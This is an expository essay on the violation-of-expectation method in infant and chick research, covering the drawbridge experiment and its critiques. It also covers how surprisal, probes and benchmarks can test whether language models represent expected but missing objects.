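# Testing whether language models represent things that are expected but missing

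## The infant method and its counterpart in a language model

Developmental psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method to find out what infants expect. They show an infant an event that breaks a likely expectation and a matched event that does not, and compare the infant's responses. In a simple trial, the infant watches a toy move behind a screen. The experimenter secretly removes the toy, then lowers the screen to reveal an empty stage. The infant looks at the empty stage for longer than it does after watching the toy leave. Psychologists infer that the infant expected the toy to be behind the screen, even though it was hidden.

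*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method to doubts about a claim by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget had observed that infants under 8 or 9 months do not search for an object they have just watched someone hide, and concluded that they cannot represent it. But infants may fail to search only because they cannot yet manage the movements. In the 1980s psychologists therefore turned to looking time, how long an infant watches an outcome before looking away.

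Unlike an infant, a language model, a computer program trained to predict text, can answer questions fluently, but its answers are an uncertain guide to what goes on inside it. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, notes that the reasoning a model writes out on request may be a rationalization after the fact. It would therefore be useful to have a measure that does not depend on the model's own account, and the infant method offers a pattern for one. Whether such a measure can show that a model represents something expected but missing depends on how much of the original inference about infants also holds for language models.

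### From a longer look to an expectation about the toy

Laid out in premises, the inference about the infant is this:

1. The two outcomes match in everything except how far the preceding events gave the infant reason to expect them.
2. The infant looks longer at one outcome because that outcome was unexpected.
3. An outcome can be unexpected only for an observer that had stored an expectation beforehand.
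4. The stored expectation concerned the toy, and not some other feature of the scene.

It follows that the infant represented the toy as being behind the screen while the toy was out of sight.

Matching the outcomes is harder than it sounds. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, point out that the expected and the unexpected event must look different in at least one respect, so the visual difference itself might hold the infant's gaze. An empty stage gets round much of this, since the final scene is the same in both trials and only the events before it differ. Experimenters can bring those events close together too. In the animations of Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, a toy either stops in an open door frame or travels on out of sight, and the door closes at a moment that keeps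 the toy in view equally long in both versions. (They measured the width of the infants' pupils instead of looking time.)

Even when outcomes are matched, infants may look longer for several reasons. Liu and colleagues list a response to unusual visual features, curiosity about the source of the surprise, and an error signal from expectations specifically about objects. Margoni and colleagues use "surprise" to mean only that an infant has detected a violation, partly because infants rarely make a surprised face. They accept that longer looking cannot establish that infants had an expectation until researchers have examined other explanations, such as a preference for familiar sights. Paulus (2022) thinks the method rests on too many questionable assumptions and urges psychologists to abandon it.

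Stahl and Feigenson (2017) argue in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* that if infants distinguish a surprising event from an expected one, and perceptual differences are controlled for, they must already have had an expectation. This is true almost by definition. Margoni and colleagues describe an experiment that helps show what such an expectation is about. Six-month-olds first saw a box that was either inert or able to move by itself. A screen then rose to hide the box, overlapping the edge of a second screen, and came down to reveal no box. Infants who had seen the inert box reacted as infants do when an expectation is violated. Infants who had seen the box move by itself did not, presumably because it could have slipped behind the second screen. When there was no second screen, both groups reacted. Infants who only compared how the scene looked before and after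 would have had no reason to treat the two boxes differently, so the expectation seems to have been about the box and what it could do.

A failure to look longer is much less informative. Infants under about 11.5 months do not react when an object changes color behind a screen. Margoni and colleagues think these infants may not yet include color in their record of such an event, so their failure to react need not mean they think hidden objects can change color.

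### A missing object, an expected absence and no expectation

While the screen is up, the infant may expect the toy to be behind it. It may expect no toy there, for example because it saw somebody carry it away. Or it may have no expectation about the toy, because it was looking elsewhere or has forgotten. These three states lead to different responses once the screen comes down.

| State before the screen comes down | Response to an empty stage | Response to a toy on the stage |
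|---|---|---|
| Expects the toy | Stronger (a missing object) | Ordinary |
| Expects that no toy is there | Ordinary | Stronger (an unexpected appearance) |
| Has no expectation about the toy | Ordinary | Ordinary |

"Ordinary" means the response the scene draws by itself. An infant may well look longer at a toy than at a bare floor regardless of what it expected, which is one reason experimenters pair each history with each outcome.

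Only the infant who expects no toy needs a representation of absence, meaning an internal state that stands for a particular thing not being there. The infant who expects the toy needs a record of the toy and its place. When the screen comes down, the scene doesn't match that record, and this mismatch is enough to produce the longer look, whether or not the infant goes on to register that the toy is gone. The infant with no expectation needs no record of any kind.

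Having no record of an object is different from having a record that it is absent. In *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022) explain that an animal that drops its record of a lion is left with no representation at all, not a representation that the lion is absent. They add that the mental system for tracking objects works with positions and movements, and an absent object has neither. A representation of absence can still be a distinct physical state. Szabó and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to decide whether a stimulus had appeared. Neurons specific to presence were active both when the monkey saw the stimulus and later when it decided, while neurons specific to absence became active only at the decision.

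A strong response to an empty stage, however reliable, is therefore not evidence for a representation of absence. That evidence has to come from responses to unexpected appearances. In *Limits to Infants' Knowledge of Objects*, 8-month-olds responded to the "magical" disappearance of an object as unexpected, but not to a magical appearance. Even a response to an unexpected appearance could have another explanation. An animal may have followed the toy to its new location and react because the toy is no longer at the new location, without representing the old one as empty.

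### Next-word probabilities and surprisal

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. In Katz's example, the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Tokyo" after "The capital of France is".

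Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next:

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose that after "The child opened the toy box and took out a", a model gives "doll" a probability of 1/4 and "kettle" a probability of 1/1024. Then

- the surprisal of "doll" is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits;
- the surprisal of "kettle" is −log₂(1/1024) = 10 bits.

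Each additional bit halves the probability, so the 8-bit difference means that "doll" was 256 times as probable as "kettle". Katz stresses that a model's "surprise" has only this information-theoretic meaning.

The infant trial has a fairly close counterpart in text, with surprisal in place of looking time. The opening sentences provide the history, and the matched outcome is the same closing words scored after two different histories. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) built a test on this pattern in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*. In one context a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left; in the other, Ali turns right. The sentence "The piano is right of Ali" should be more probable after the left turn. Because the sentence is the same in both cases, a model cannot succeed just by favoring common words. Even so, the accuracy of the 20 open models they tested correlated strongly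 with surface features such as word frequency, which barely affected human readers.

Infants may look longer at an event for many reasons, so researchers have to infer that the event was unexpected. Surprisal requires no such inference, because it is by definition a measure of how unexpected a word is under the model's own probabilities. The claim that the expectation concerns the object still needs support. A language model predicts words, and a low probability for "toy" may reflect an internal record of where the toy is, or only statistics about which words tend to occur together.

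### Activations, probes and world models

To tell these apart, researchers examine the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the toy is on the stage at a given point in a story. A world model here means a set of internal states that represent the objects and relations in a situation and change as the situation changes.

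Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the idea a precise form. Let *W* be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into input data, *f*₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations, and *g* the probe. The activations contain a world model if

$$g(f_1(\alpha(W))) = \varphi(W)$$

where φ gives a simplified description of the world. For the toy, *W* is the room, α is the writing of the story, and φ is the answer to the question whether the toy is on the stage. Reading the activations has to give the same answer as inspecting the room. Both *g* and φ must be simple functions, since a sufficiently complicated probe could do all the work by itself.

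Li and colleagues add the condition that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the same answer directly from the input. Statistics about which words occur together already contain rough information about geography and social relations, so a probe may find that information in the activations even if the network didn't compute it. Similarly, a probe for the toy's absence might succeed just by detecting the word "removed". Researchers can also test causally by changing the activations and checking whether the model's output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

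Accurate prediction does not prove that a system has an internal model either. Li and colleagues observe that a lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly, but that calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) summarizes mixed results from trained networks. Networks trained on move lists from the board game Othello developed internal board states that supported predictions even for positions that cannot arise in play. Networks trained on routes through a city predicted almost perfectly despite having an incoherent internal map, and networks trained on planetary orbits failed to recover Newton's mechanics.

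### What stands in for the empty stage

When a film shows an empty stage, its frames contain pixels where the toy should be, and a video model can compare those pixels with its prediction. Text has no equivalent of those pixels. If a toy goes behind a screen in a story and the writer never mentions it again, there is no word at which to measure surprisal, and the toy's absence looks the same as that of everything else the writer left out. The writer can add "the stage was empty", but this states what the infant had to notice for itself.

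The design of the models may add to the difficulty. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each token gathers information from earlier tokens by matching itself against a vector called a "key" that each earlier token has. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AbsenceBench* that the models they tested did badly at naming lines deleted from a poem because deleted lines have no keys. When they put a visible placeholder in each gap, scores rose sharply, which fits this explanation.

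Writers also seldom state the obvious, which Ivanova and colleagues discuss as reporting bias. A sentence saying that a toy was still where somebody had put it may be improbable because few people would bother to write it, even though the event is expected. Surprisal does not distinguish this kind of improbability from that of a sentence describing an unexpected event.

Researchers therefore have to approach a missing thing indirectly. They have five main measures:

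- They can read the probability of the missing word. The text stops just before the word is due ("The screen came down, and on the stage stood the"), and the model's probability for "toy" shows how far it predicted the toy before any outcome. Katz warns that probability spreads over variants of the same answer, so the figure for a single form can mislead.
- They can measure the surprisal of the words after the gap. In "I know that the child dropped yesterday", the word "yesterday" comes where the reader is due an object. In "I know what the child dropped yesterday", the word "what" makes the gap legitimate, and "yesterday" should have a lower surprisal. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) used comparisons of this kind. They reveal an expectation about a missing part of a sentence, which need not involve any record of a missing thing.
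- They can measure the surprisal of later words that presuppose the thing. "The child picked the toy up from the stage" should be less probable if somebody has already carried the toy out. *When Context Misleads* (2026) applied the idea to "again", which presupposes an earlier event, and found that the surprisal of a critical word differed reliably between coherent and incoherent discourse in all the Dutch-only models tested.
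- They can probe the internal activations. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts about objects in seven boxes, and trained some probes to read where an object was and others to read whether the text had mentioned it at all. The check on mention is needed because "not in any box" is true both of an object that somebody took out and of one that never came up.
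- They can ask the model directly. Fu and colleagues gave models a complete document and a cut version and asked what was missing. Such answers are easy to score, but Ivanova and colleagues cite evidence that on a range of tasks models do worse when asked outright than their word probabilities would suggest, because they also have to make sense of the instructions. A correct answer leaves its own doubt, since the model may have worked out the absence only when the question came.

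## The drawbridge experiment and the dispute over longer looking

In the drawbridge experiment, one of the most cited uses of looking time, infants see a screen swing through a space that a hidden box should fill. They never see an empty place where the box should be. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, reasoned that an infant could find this odd only if it took account of a box it could no longer see. Other psychologists have proposed several reasons why an infant might look longer without representing the box, and most of these would also apply to similar experiments.

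### A screen that should have stopped

Baillargeon and colleagues showed 21 infants, with an average age of 5 months and 12 days, a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a small stage. The screen started flat with its free edge toward the infant, rotated 180 degrees with nothing in its way until it lay flat on the far side, and then swung back. The researchers repeated this movement until the infant habituated, meaning that the infant's looking time over three trials in a row fell to half or less of what it was over the first three. This took a little over seven trials on average.

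They then stood a yellow box behind the screen and alternated between two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box at 120 degrees, and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, then came back and revealed the box in its original place. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror. When the screen touched the box, they switched the lights so that the infant saw the reflection of an identical stage with no box in the screen's path. They also switched the lights during habituation so that the slight flicker would not be new to the infant.

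By this stage the infants were familiar with the full rotation, but the 120-degree rotation was new to them. An infant that had forgotten the box could respond only to the movement, so Baillargeon and colleagues expected such an infant to look longer at the possible event. Instead, the infants looked for about 25 seconds at the impossible event and 14 at the possible one, according to Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues (2000) in *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, a joint response by critics of the experiment. Another 22 infants saw the same two rotations with the box off to one side and showed no overall preference.

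Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants and removed the box for the control groups. The first experiment had 24 infants of about 4½ months, half of them controls. The second had 40 infants of between 3½ and 4 months, again half of them controls, and the third had 24 infants of about 3½ months, who saw a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box. In the second and third experiments, the infants as a whole had no reliable preference. But Baillargeon noticed in the second that infants who had habituated within six or seven trials responded like the older ones, while slower infants did not. Dividing a sample after seeing the data is weak evidence, but the third experiment gave the same pattern with the same division.

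| Infants | Seconds looking at the full rotation | Seconds looking at the shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months, box in the path | about 25 | 14.3 |
| 4½ months, box in the path | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box in the path, fast to habituate | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box in the path, slow to habituate | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, toy in the path, fast to habituate | 22.0 | 14.2 |
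| 3½ months, toy in the path, slow to habituate | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The box added 14.1 seconds to the time 4½-month-olds spent looking at the full rotation (29.2 − 15.1) and only 1.5 seconds to the time they spent looking at the shorter one (17.7 − 16.2), a difference of 12.6 seconds. The argument about expectation depends more on this difference than on the simple preference for the impossible event, because the subtraction removes any preference for the full rotation alone or the box alone.

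The inference also assumes that the infant expects one solid thing not to pass through another, an assumption the empty-stage trial does not need. An infant that remembered the box but lacked this expectation would have no reason to look longer.

### A preference for more motion

Rivera, Wakeley and Langer proposed in 1999 that infants look longer at the impossible event simply because they like to watch things move, and the screen moves farther in that event. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, describe the two experiments behind this proposal. In one, infants looked longer at the impossible event without first being habituated to the full rotation. In the other, infants looked longer at a 180-degree rotation than at a 112-degree rotation when there was no box.

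Baillargeon's control groups seem to answer this, because infants who saw the two rotations without a box looked about equally at both. The critics object in their joint reply that these infants had first habituated to the full rotation, which would have reduced any initial preference for it. That is a fair point about the control group alone, but the infants who saw the box had gone through the same habituation, so their preference should have fallen just as much. A preference for motion could explain the difference between the groups only if it grew stronger when a box was present, and the critics would need to give a reason for that.

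Bogartz and colleagues do offer an explanation for the 1985 version. The box was visible for 2 seconds in each 12-second cycle of the impossible event, and for 2 seconds in each 8-second cycle of the possible event. Infants who wanted to see the new box for a certain amount of time would therefore have had to watch the impossible event for longer. Bogartz and colleagues calculate that the infants saw the box for about 4 seconds in each event, which fits this explanation. The problem could not have shown up in the control group, because the box at the side never went out of sight.

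This explanation does not apply to the 1987 experiment. Baillargeon added a pause to the possible event, so that the screen hid the box for 8 seconds out of 10 in one event and 7 out of 9 in the other. With those timings, the 4½-month-olds saw the box for about 50% longer during the impossible event. The critics point out that the pause created a new imbalance, because the screen now moved for a larger share of the impossible event than of the possible one. But the infants in the no-box group saw the same movements with the same pause, and they did not look longer at the full rotation.

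A simpler remedy is to equalize the motion where the events allow it. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, habituated infants to one animated ball chasing another, then showed endings in which the chaser did or did not catch its target. They controlled the total amount of motion in the two endings. This is hard to do with a drawbridge because the violation is that the screen moves too far.

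### A preference for the familiar

Infants may prefer to keep watching an event until they have processed it, and only then prefer something new. If the infants in the 1985 experiment were still processing the full rotation when the test began, they might have looked longer at the impossible event because it contained that familiar movement. The design was meant to make a preference for novelty work against the hypothesis, but in that case a preference for familiarity would have favored it.

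Bogartz and colleagues put the two explanations into one model. Let *L* be an infant's general level of looking, *C*<sub>S</sub> the effect of a change in the screen's rotation since habituation, *C*<sub>B</sub> the effect of a change in whether there is a box, and *P* the effect of impossibility. The model adds each effect when the change or the impossibility is there and subtracts it when it is not. After habituation to the full rotation with no box, looking times should be

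$$\text{impossible event} = L - C_S + C_B + P$$

$$\text{possible event} = L + C_S + C_B - P$$

and the difference between them is

$$2P - 2C_S$$

The difference is positive if impossibility prolongs looking (a positive *P*) or if the infant prefers the familiar rotation (a negative *C*<sub>S</sub>). Habituating infants only to the full rotation and testing them on these two events therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

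To separate them, Bogartz and colleagues habituated a third of 36 infants, aged about 5½ months, to the full rotation alone, a third to the possible event and a third to the impossible event. Every infant then saw all three events and a short rotation without a box. Infants looked longest, for about 20 seconds, when both the rotation and the presence of the box had changed since habituation. Adding *P* to the model explained almost nothing further (*p* = 0.92). Infants habituated to the full rotation alone looked longer at the possible event than at the impossible event (18.7 seconds against 13.9), though this difference was not reliable.

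In a second experiment, 52 infants watched either the full or the shorter rotation, without a box, for three or seven trials. In the test, infants looked longer at the familiar rotation if they had watched three trials and at the new one if they had watched seven. Those who had watched the full rotation therefore looked longer at the impossible event after three trials, but at the possible event after seven. In the joint reply, the critics report that Schilling found a similar reversal in 4-month-olds between 7 and 12 trials. They also cite Cashon and Cohen's *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events* (2000), which used computer animations. In that study, the infants who looked longer at the impossible event were those who had failed to habituate in up to 20 trials.

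These experiments establish that familiarity can produce the original result, but it is less clear whether it did so in Baillargeon's laboratory. In the model, the preference for the familiar rotation does not depend on the box, so Baillargeon's no-box group should have shown it too, and they did not. The critics respond that Cashon and Cohen's non-habituators showed a nearly significant preference for the full rotation without a box. That supports the familiarity account of Cashon and Cohen's infants, but does not explain why Baillargeon's control infants looked equally long at both rotations.

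Baillargeon's slow habituators also pose a problem for the critics. If incomplete habituation produces the effect, the infants who habituated slowly or not at all should have looked longest at the impossible event. Instead, they looked slightly longer at the possible one in both experiments. A critic could answer that the fast habituators were less familiar with the rotation because they had spent less time watching it (181 seconds in total in the second experiment, against 255 for the slow habituators). But then critics could classify the same infants as familiar or unfamiliar with the rotation depending on the result, unless researchers measure that familiarity independently.

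According to the joint reply, Baillargeon also objected that habituating infants to an impossible event might confuse them and that one trial with each test event was too few. The critics answer that infants took no longer to habituate to the impossible event than to the others, though a surprising event should have held their attention longer. With twelve infants in each habituation group, the failure to find an effect of impossibility is weaker evidence than the reversal between three and seven trials.

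### All the combinations, with a second measure

*Infant cognition* (2009) describes the general problem as a confound between an event's plausibility and its novelty or familiarity, and recommends factorial designs, which test every combination of the factors' levels. Sirois and Jackson (2012), in *Pupil Dilation and Object Permanence in Infants*, applied this to the drawbridge with 10-month-olds. They crossed the angle of rotation with whether an object was present, and measured pupil width as well as looking time. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as in dim light.

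According to Pätzold and Liszkowski, the infants looked longer when the screen rotated 180 degrees despite a box in its way. But they also looked longer at the full rotation regardless of what they had habituated to, and longer at events with a box whether or not those events were possible. The impossible event has both the full rotation and the box, so these two preferences would make infants look at it longest even if they noticed nothing wrong. Their pupils also showed no sign of a special response to the violation. Sirois and Jackson concluded that the infants were responding to what they saw, and that the results do not support object permanence even at 10 months.

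Pätzold and Liszkowski reasonably object that Sirois and Jackson never showed that their pupil measure could detect a violation in this task, for example by testing older children who certainly know that hidden objects persist. Without that evidence, the lack of a pupil response may only mean that the measure was not sensitive enough.

The looking times are harder to dismiss, and the studies disagree about the interaction, or difference of differences. Baillargeon found one in 1987, but Sirois and Jackson did not find one of the kind that object permanence would predict. Bogartz and colleagues had already questioned the statistics behind Baillargeon's result. She tested the effect with 126 degrees of freedom (the number of independent pieces of information behind an estimate), but they think the correct number was 22. Too high a number makes a result look more certain than it is, though the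 result may still be right.

They also call the effect fragile because it depended on order. In the first 1987 experiment, infants who saw the full rotation first looked at it for 24.2 seconds and at the shorter one for 14.5, while infants who saw the shorter rotation first looked about equally at both. But these averages include both infants who saw a box and infants who did not, so they cannot show that the effect disappeared in half of the box group. In 1985, infants looked longer at the impossible event whichever event they saw first.

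### New objects and other people's attention

An outcome that violates an infant's expectation is often also new to the infant. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, tried to separate violation from novelty with twenty 6-month-olds. In the habituation trials, a hand placed a toy, either a hedgehog or a snail, behind a screen, and the screen came down to reveal it. Ten infants then saw the hand hide the other toy, and the screen came down to reveal that toy, which was new but matched what the hand had hidden. The other ten saw the hand hide the usual toy, but the screen came down to reveal the other one.

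Looking time rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them, but the groups differed in how often the infants turned to look at their parent. On the first test trial, infants who saw the switched toy did so 1.9 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who saw the new toy, and only the switch produced a significant rise over habituation. The groups were small and the difference did not last beyond the first trial. Still, the looking times suggest that an infant may look longer at a violation merely because its outcome is new, a problem that the empty-stage trial avoids.

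Trials with identical outcomes can still differ, because the earlier events may leave stronger memories in one trial than in another. Falck, Brinck and Lindgren (2014), in *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, develop this idea for experiments in which infants watch somebody else watching an object. In one such experiment, 7-month-olds saw a ball roll behind a barrier and then leave the scene. For some infants, an animated figure was there to see the ball leave; for others, the figure had already gone. When the barrier came down, there was no ball, and infants looked longer if the figure had not seen the ball leave.

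The usual explanation is that the infants were influenced by the figure's false belief that the ball was still there. Falck and colleagues suggest instead that infants take more interest in whatever others attend to and remember it better. Infants who saw the figure watch the ball leave would remember its leaving better and be less surprised to find it gone. They ran no experiment to test this explanation, and they accept that it cannot by itself explain a well-known study of 15-month-olds with two hiding places. It also doesn't apply to the drawbridge experiment, where nobody on the stage watches the box. But it matters for any experiment on missing objects that includes a person, because a weak memory of an object's departure could be mistaken for an expectation that the object is still there.

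### When more surprise brings less looking

The arguments so far mostly assume that infants look longer at events that surprise them. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) found that infants look away from events that are too predictable or too surprising. Looking time would then rise with surprise up to a point and fall beyond it.

With a curve of that shape, an infant looks longer at the more surprising of two events if both lie on the rising side, but for less time if both lie on the falling side. If the events lie on opposite sides, the two looking times may be equal even though the infant distinguishes the events. A difference of 10 seconds also need not mean twice as much surprise as a difference of 5 seconds.

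This weakens one of the critics' arguments. Bogartz and colleagues found that infants habituating to the impossible event looked at it for a total of 170 seconds, compared with about 244 for each of the other two events, and took this as a sign that it did not surprise them. If very surprising events make infants look away, the shorter time is no longer good evidence that they weren't surprised. But this doesn't help the defenders much, because if they could count both longer and shorter looking as surprise, almost any result would confirm the expectation. An experimenter who uses the curve has to predict beforehand whether infants will look longer or shorter, preferably with events at several levels of predictability.

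### Whether looking time is too thin a measure

Haith objected in 1998 to rich interpretations of infants' looking in general. As Dunn and Bremner summarize his argument, knowledge-based explanations are not parsimonious when a preference for the new or the familiar could also make infants look longer. According to the critics' joint reply, Baillargeon answered that one coherent explanation of many findings is more parsimonious than a separate explanation for each experiment. The critics respond that knowledge-based explanations also change from study to study, since each assumes that infants have a different piece of knowledge.

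Meltzoff and Moore, quoted by Bogartz and colleagues, offer a more specific alternative. They propose that the infant remembers the box in its place, later sees that place without the box, and looks longer because the two do not match. The infant must remember how the scene looked, but need not believe that the box continued to exist behind the screen. This is a serious alternative explanation for results from tests of missing objects, because an infant who sees an empty stage can make exactly that comparison. The best evidence against it is the experiment with the inert and self-moving boxes, which Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon use to defend the method.

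If looking time gives limited information, other measures might add to it. Stahl and Feigenson list brain activity, glances at the parent and changes in facial expression as further responses to surprising events. Liu and colleagues scanned the brains of 49 adults as they watched the kind of events used in infant research. Areas involved in directed attention responded differently to expected and unexpected events, as did an area involved in predicting how objects behave. Early visual areas did not, so the response in adults is not purely visual. The same may be true of infants, but Liu and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how far adult brains are a guide to infant brains.

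Looking time can also disagree with other measures of what infants expect. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, showed 9-month-olds an animated fish that swam under a disk and came out toward one of two toys. After the toys had changed places, the infants looked longer when the fish went to a different toy than before, which suggests that they had registered which toy it was after. But before the fish reappeared, their glances ahead did not go to that toy and, if anything, went to the old location. The two measures agreed only in children past their third birthday. Both may be valid, since glances ahead record what a child anticipates and looking time records how it responds to a completed event, but a researcher cannot assume that they reflect the same expectation.

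Infants' behavior after a violation may be more informative than a second measure of their surprise. In experiments from 2015, Stahl and Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to pass through a wall or one that the wall stopped. Given a choice between the ball and a new toy, infants who had seen the violation played mostly with the ball, and the others played mostly with the toy. Infants tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through something solid and to drop one that had seemed to float in midair. Infants who had seen a violation were also better at learning that the object made a hidden sound. Control experiments showed that the better learning was not due to longer exposure to the object or a general liking for objects that had behaved oddly.

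A preference for motion or for familiar sights would not explain why infants bang one object and drop another. Liu and colleagues mention another result that supports the same conclusion: infants stop exploring the ball if they learn that the wall has an archway through it. In later experiments in a science museum, Stahl and Feigenson found that children aged 3 to 6 learned new words better after surprising events, but only words for whatever had behaved surprisingly. These results are good evidence that older infants and children have expectations about objects and use them. They do not settle how to interpret the drawbridge experiment, because the infants in it were less than half as old as the youngest participants in these studies.

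### Controls for an infant experiment

Paulus called for abandoning the method, and Stahl and Kibbe replied. The evidence favors a position between the two. The drawbridge experiment is weak evidence that infants of 3½ to 5 months represent a hidden box, because its two main events differ in motion and familiarity, and crossed versions have not confirmed the effect. But most of the objections concern events that look different, and they are much weaker when two different sequences of events end in the same scene. Pätzold and Liszkowski used their doorway animations instead of a drawbridge for this reason.

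An experimenter who keeps the method can guard against each known confound:

| Confound | Control |
|---|---|
| One event contains more motion | Equalize total motion, as Wagner and Carey did, or show the same movements without the object, as Baillargeon did |
| The infant prefers a familiar event, or a new one, because of how much it has seen | Vary the habituation event and the number of trials, and test every group on every event, as Bogartz and colleagues did |
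| The infant likes the object or the movement for its own sake | Cross the two and look for a difference of differences, as Sirois and Jackson did |
| The outcome contains something new | Show the same outcome after both histories, or add a new but legitimate outcome, as Dunn and Bremner did |
| The object is in view for a larger share of one event | Match the timing of hiding and reappearance |
| The response depends on which event comes first | Show each event first to half the infants, and report the two orders separately for each condition |
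| Another person's attention strengthens the memory of one history | Keep that person's attention the same in both histories |
| A parent or observer influences the result | Cover the parent's eyes, and keep observers from seeing the events |
| The infant turns away from a very surprising event | Use several levels of predictability, and fix the expected direction beforehand |
| The measure may be unable to detect a violation | Show first that it does so in older children |

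## Infants and chicks shown objects that vanish or appear

A crossed design adds a second ending to the empty-stage trial. The toy either stays behind the screen or leaves, and the screen then drops to reveal either an empty stage or the toy. Two of the four combinations probably violate the observer's expectations, either because a toy that stayed is missing or because a toy that left appears. Experimenters have used these combinations with infants and week-old chicks, partly to find out whether an observer without language can expect an object to be absent.

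### What the crossed design controls for

Experimenters compare responses to the same scene after different earlier events, which removes any effect of the scene, such as its brightness. In Pätzold and Liszkowski's doorway experiments, for example, infants' pupils were wider when the door opened on an empty space than when it opened on a toy, whatever had happened before.

The histories may have effects of their own too. An infant that has watched a toy stop may be more alert than one that has watched a toy leave, and may still be more alert when the screen comes down. Let *a* be the amount by which the "stays" history raises the response to either scene, *m* the extra response to a missing object, and *u* the extra response to an unexpected appearance. The effect of history is the response after the toy stayed minus the response after it left:

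$$\text{effect on the response to the empty scene} = a + m$$

$$\text{effect on the response to the toy} = a - u$$

The difference of differences is then

$$(a + m) - (a - u) = m + u$$

The lingering effect of the history, *a*, cancels out in the difference of differences, but not in a comparison of the empty scenes alone, which gives *a* + *m*. However, the difference of differences does not separate *m* from *u*. An observer that responds strongly to missing objects and ignores unexpected appearances may produce the same figure as one that responds moderately to both. To separate *m* from *u*, a researcher also needs a reason to think *a* is small.

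Crossing does not remove every confound. In both violations, the scene differs from what the observer last saw, since a toy has either disappeared or appeared. Comparing the scene with a remembered one, as Meltzoff and Moore proposed, would therefore also produce a positive difference of differences. A balanced design also makes violations as common as ordinary outcomes, so an observer that learns from the series of trials has less and less reason to expect either outcome.

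### Eight-month-olds and magical appearances

Wynn and Chiang (1998) compared the two violations directly in *Limits to Infants' Knowledge of Objects*. They report that 8-month-olds respond to a magical disappearance but not to a magical appearance. They call this limit surprising because other evidence suggests that infants expect objects to exist continuously. An object that comes from nowhere violates that expectation as much as one that vanishes. As Pätzold and Liszkowski describe the experiments, infants did not look longer at an unexpected toy, whether it was alone or beside a toy that belonged there.

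The infants may have stopped representing the toy once it left, so seeing a toy on the stage didn't contradict any expectation. Or they may have expected an empty stage, but less firmly than they would expect a hidden toy to still be there. A toy that appears could be a second one that was behind the screen all along, while a missing toy has no equally simple explanation.

Experiments on how infants understand number suggest that they notice when somebody takes an object away from a hidden group, which makes the result more puzzling. Pätzold and Liszkowski think zero may be a special case that children master much later. The asymmetry also appears in pigeons and human adults. Szabó and colleagues cite experiments in which both readily learned that the presence of a stimulus signaled a reward, but had trouble learning that its absence did.

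### Brain activity while the object is out of sight

A response to the outcome comes after the expectation it is supposed to reveal, but researchers can use brain recordings to look for the expectation before the outcome. *Representing occluded objects in the human infant brain* (Kaufman, Csibra and Johnson, 2003) used EEG (scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity) with 6-month-olds. It found a burst of fast "gamma" activity over the temporal lobe when an object was hidden, and again when the infants had reason to expect it to reappear.

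Kampis, Parise and colleagues (2015), in *Neural signatures for sustaining object representations attributed to others*, tested this with a more closely matched control. Fifteen 8-month-olds watched a box with two open sides. In one condition, the box held an object and turned until the infant could no longer see inside. In the other, the object first disintegrated in full view, and the empty box then made the same movement. Gamma activity rose above baseline when the box hid the object (0.09 microvolts) and fell below baseline when the box was empty (−0.07).

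This is good evidence that infants' brains treat a hidden object differently from a hidden empty space before any outcome could surprise them. *Oscillatory Activity in the Infant Brain and the Representation of Small Numbers* reports that two hidden objects produced more gamma activity than one, as expected if the activity reflects how much the infant is keeping in mind. The activity is less certain evidence of what the infant itself believes. In a second study, Kampis and colleagues also found gamma activity when the infant saw the object disintegrate but an actor on the screen did not. They conclude that infants were keeping track of the actor's false belief. If so, gamma activity does not always mean that the infant itself believes the object is there. Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that, because the activity is so brief, it may be only a trace of the object that lasts less than a second.

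None of these recordings shows a separate signal for absence. Szabó (2019), in *The representation of absence of objects*, looked for one in 6-month-olds. Hidden objects produced activity in prefrontal and temporal areas, but objects that vanished or mingled with identical ones produced no specific activity. The method may have missed the signal, but the recordings fit the idea that infants drop their record of an object that has gone.

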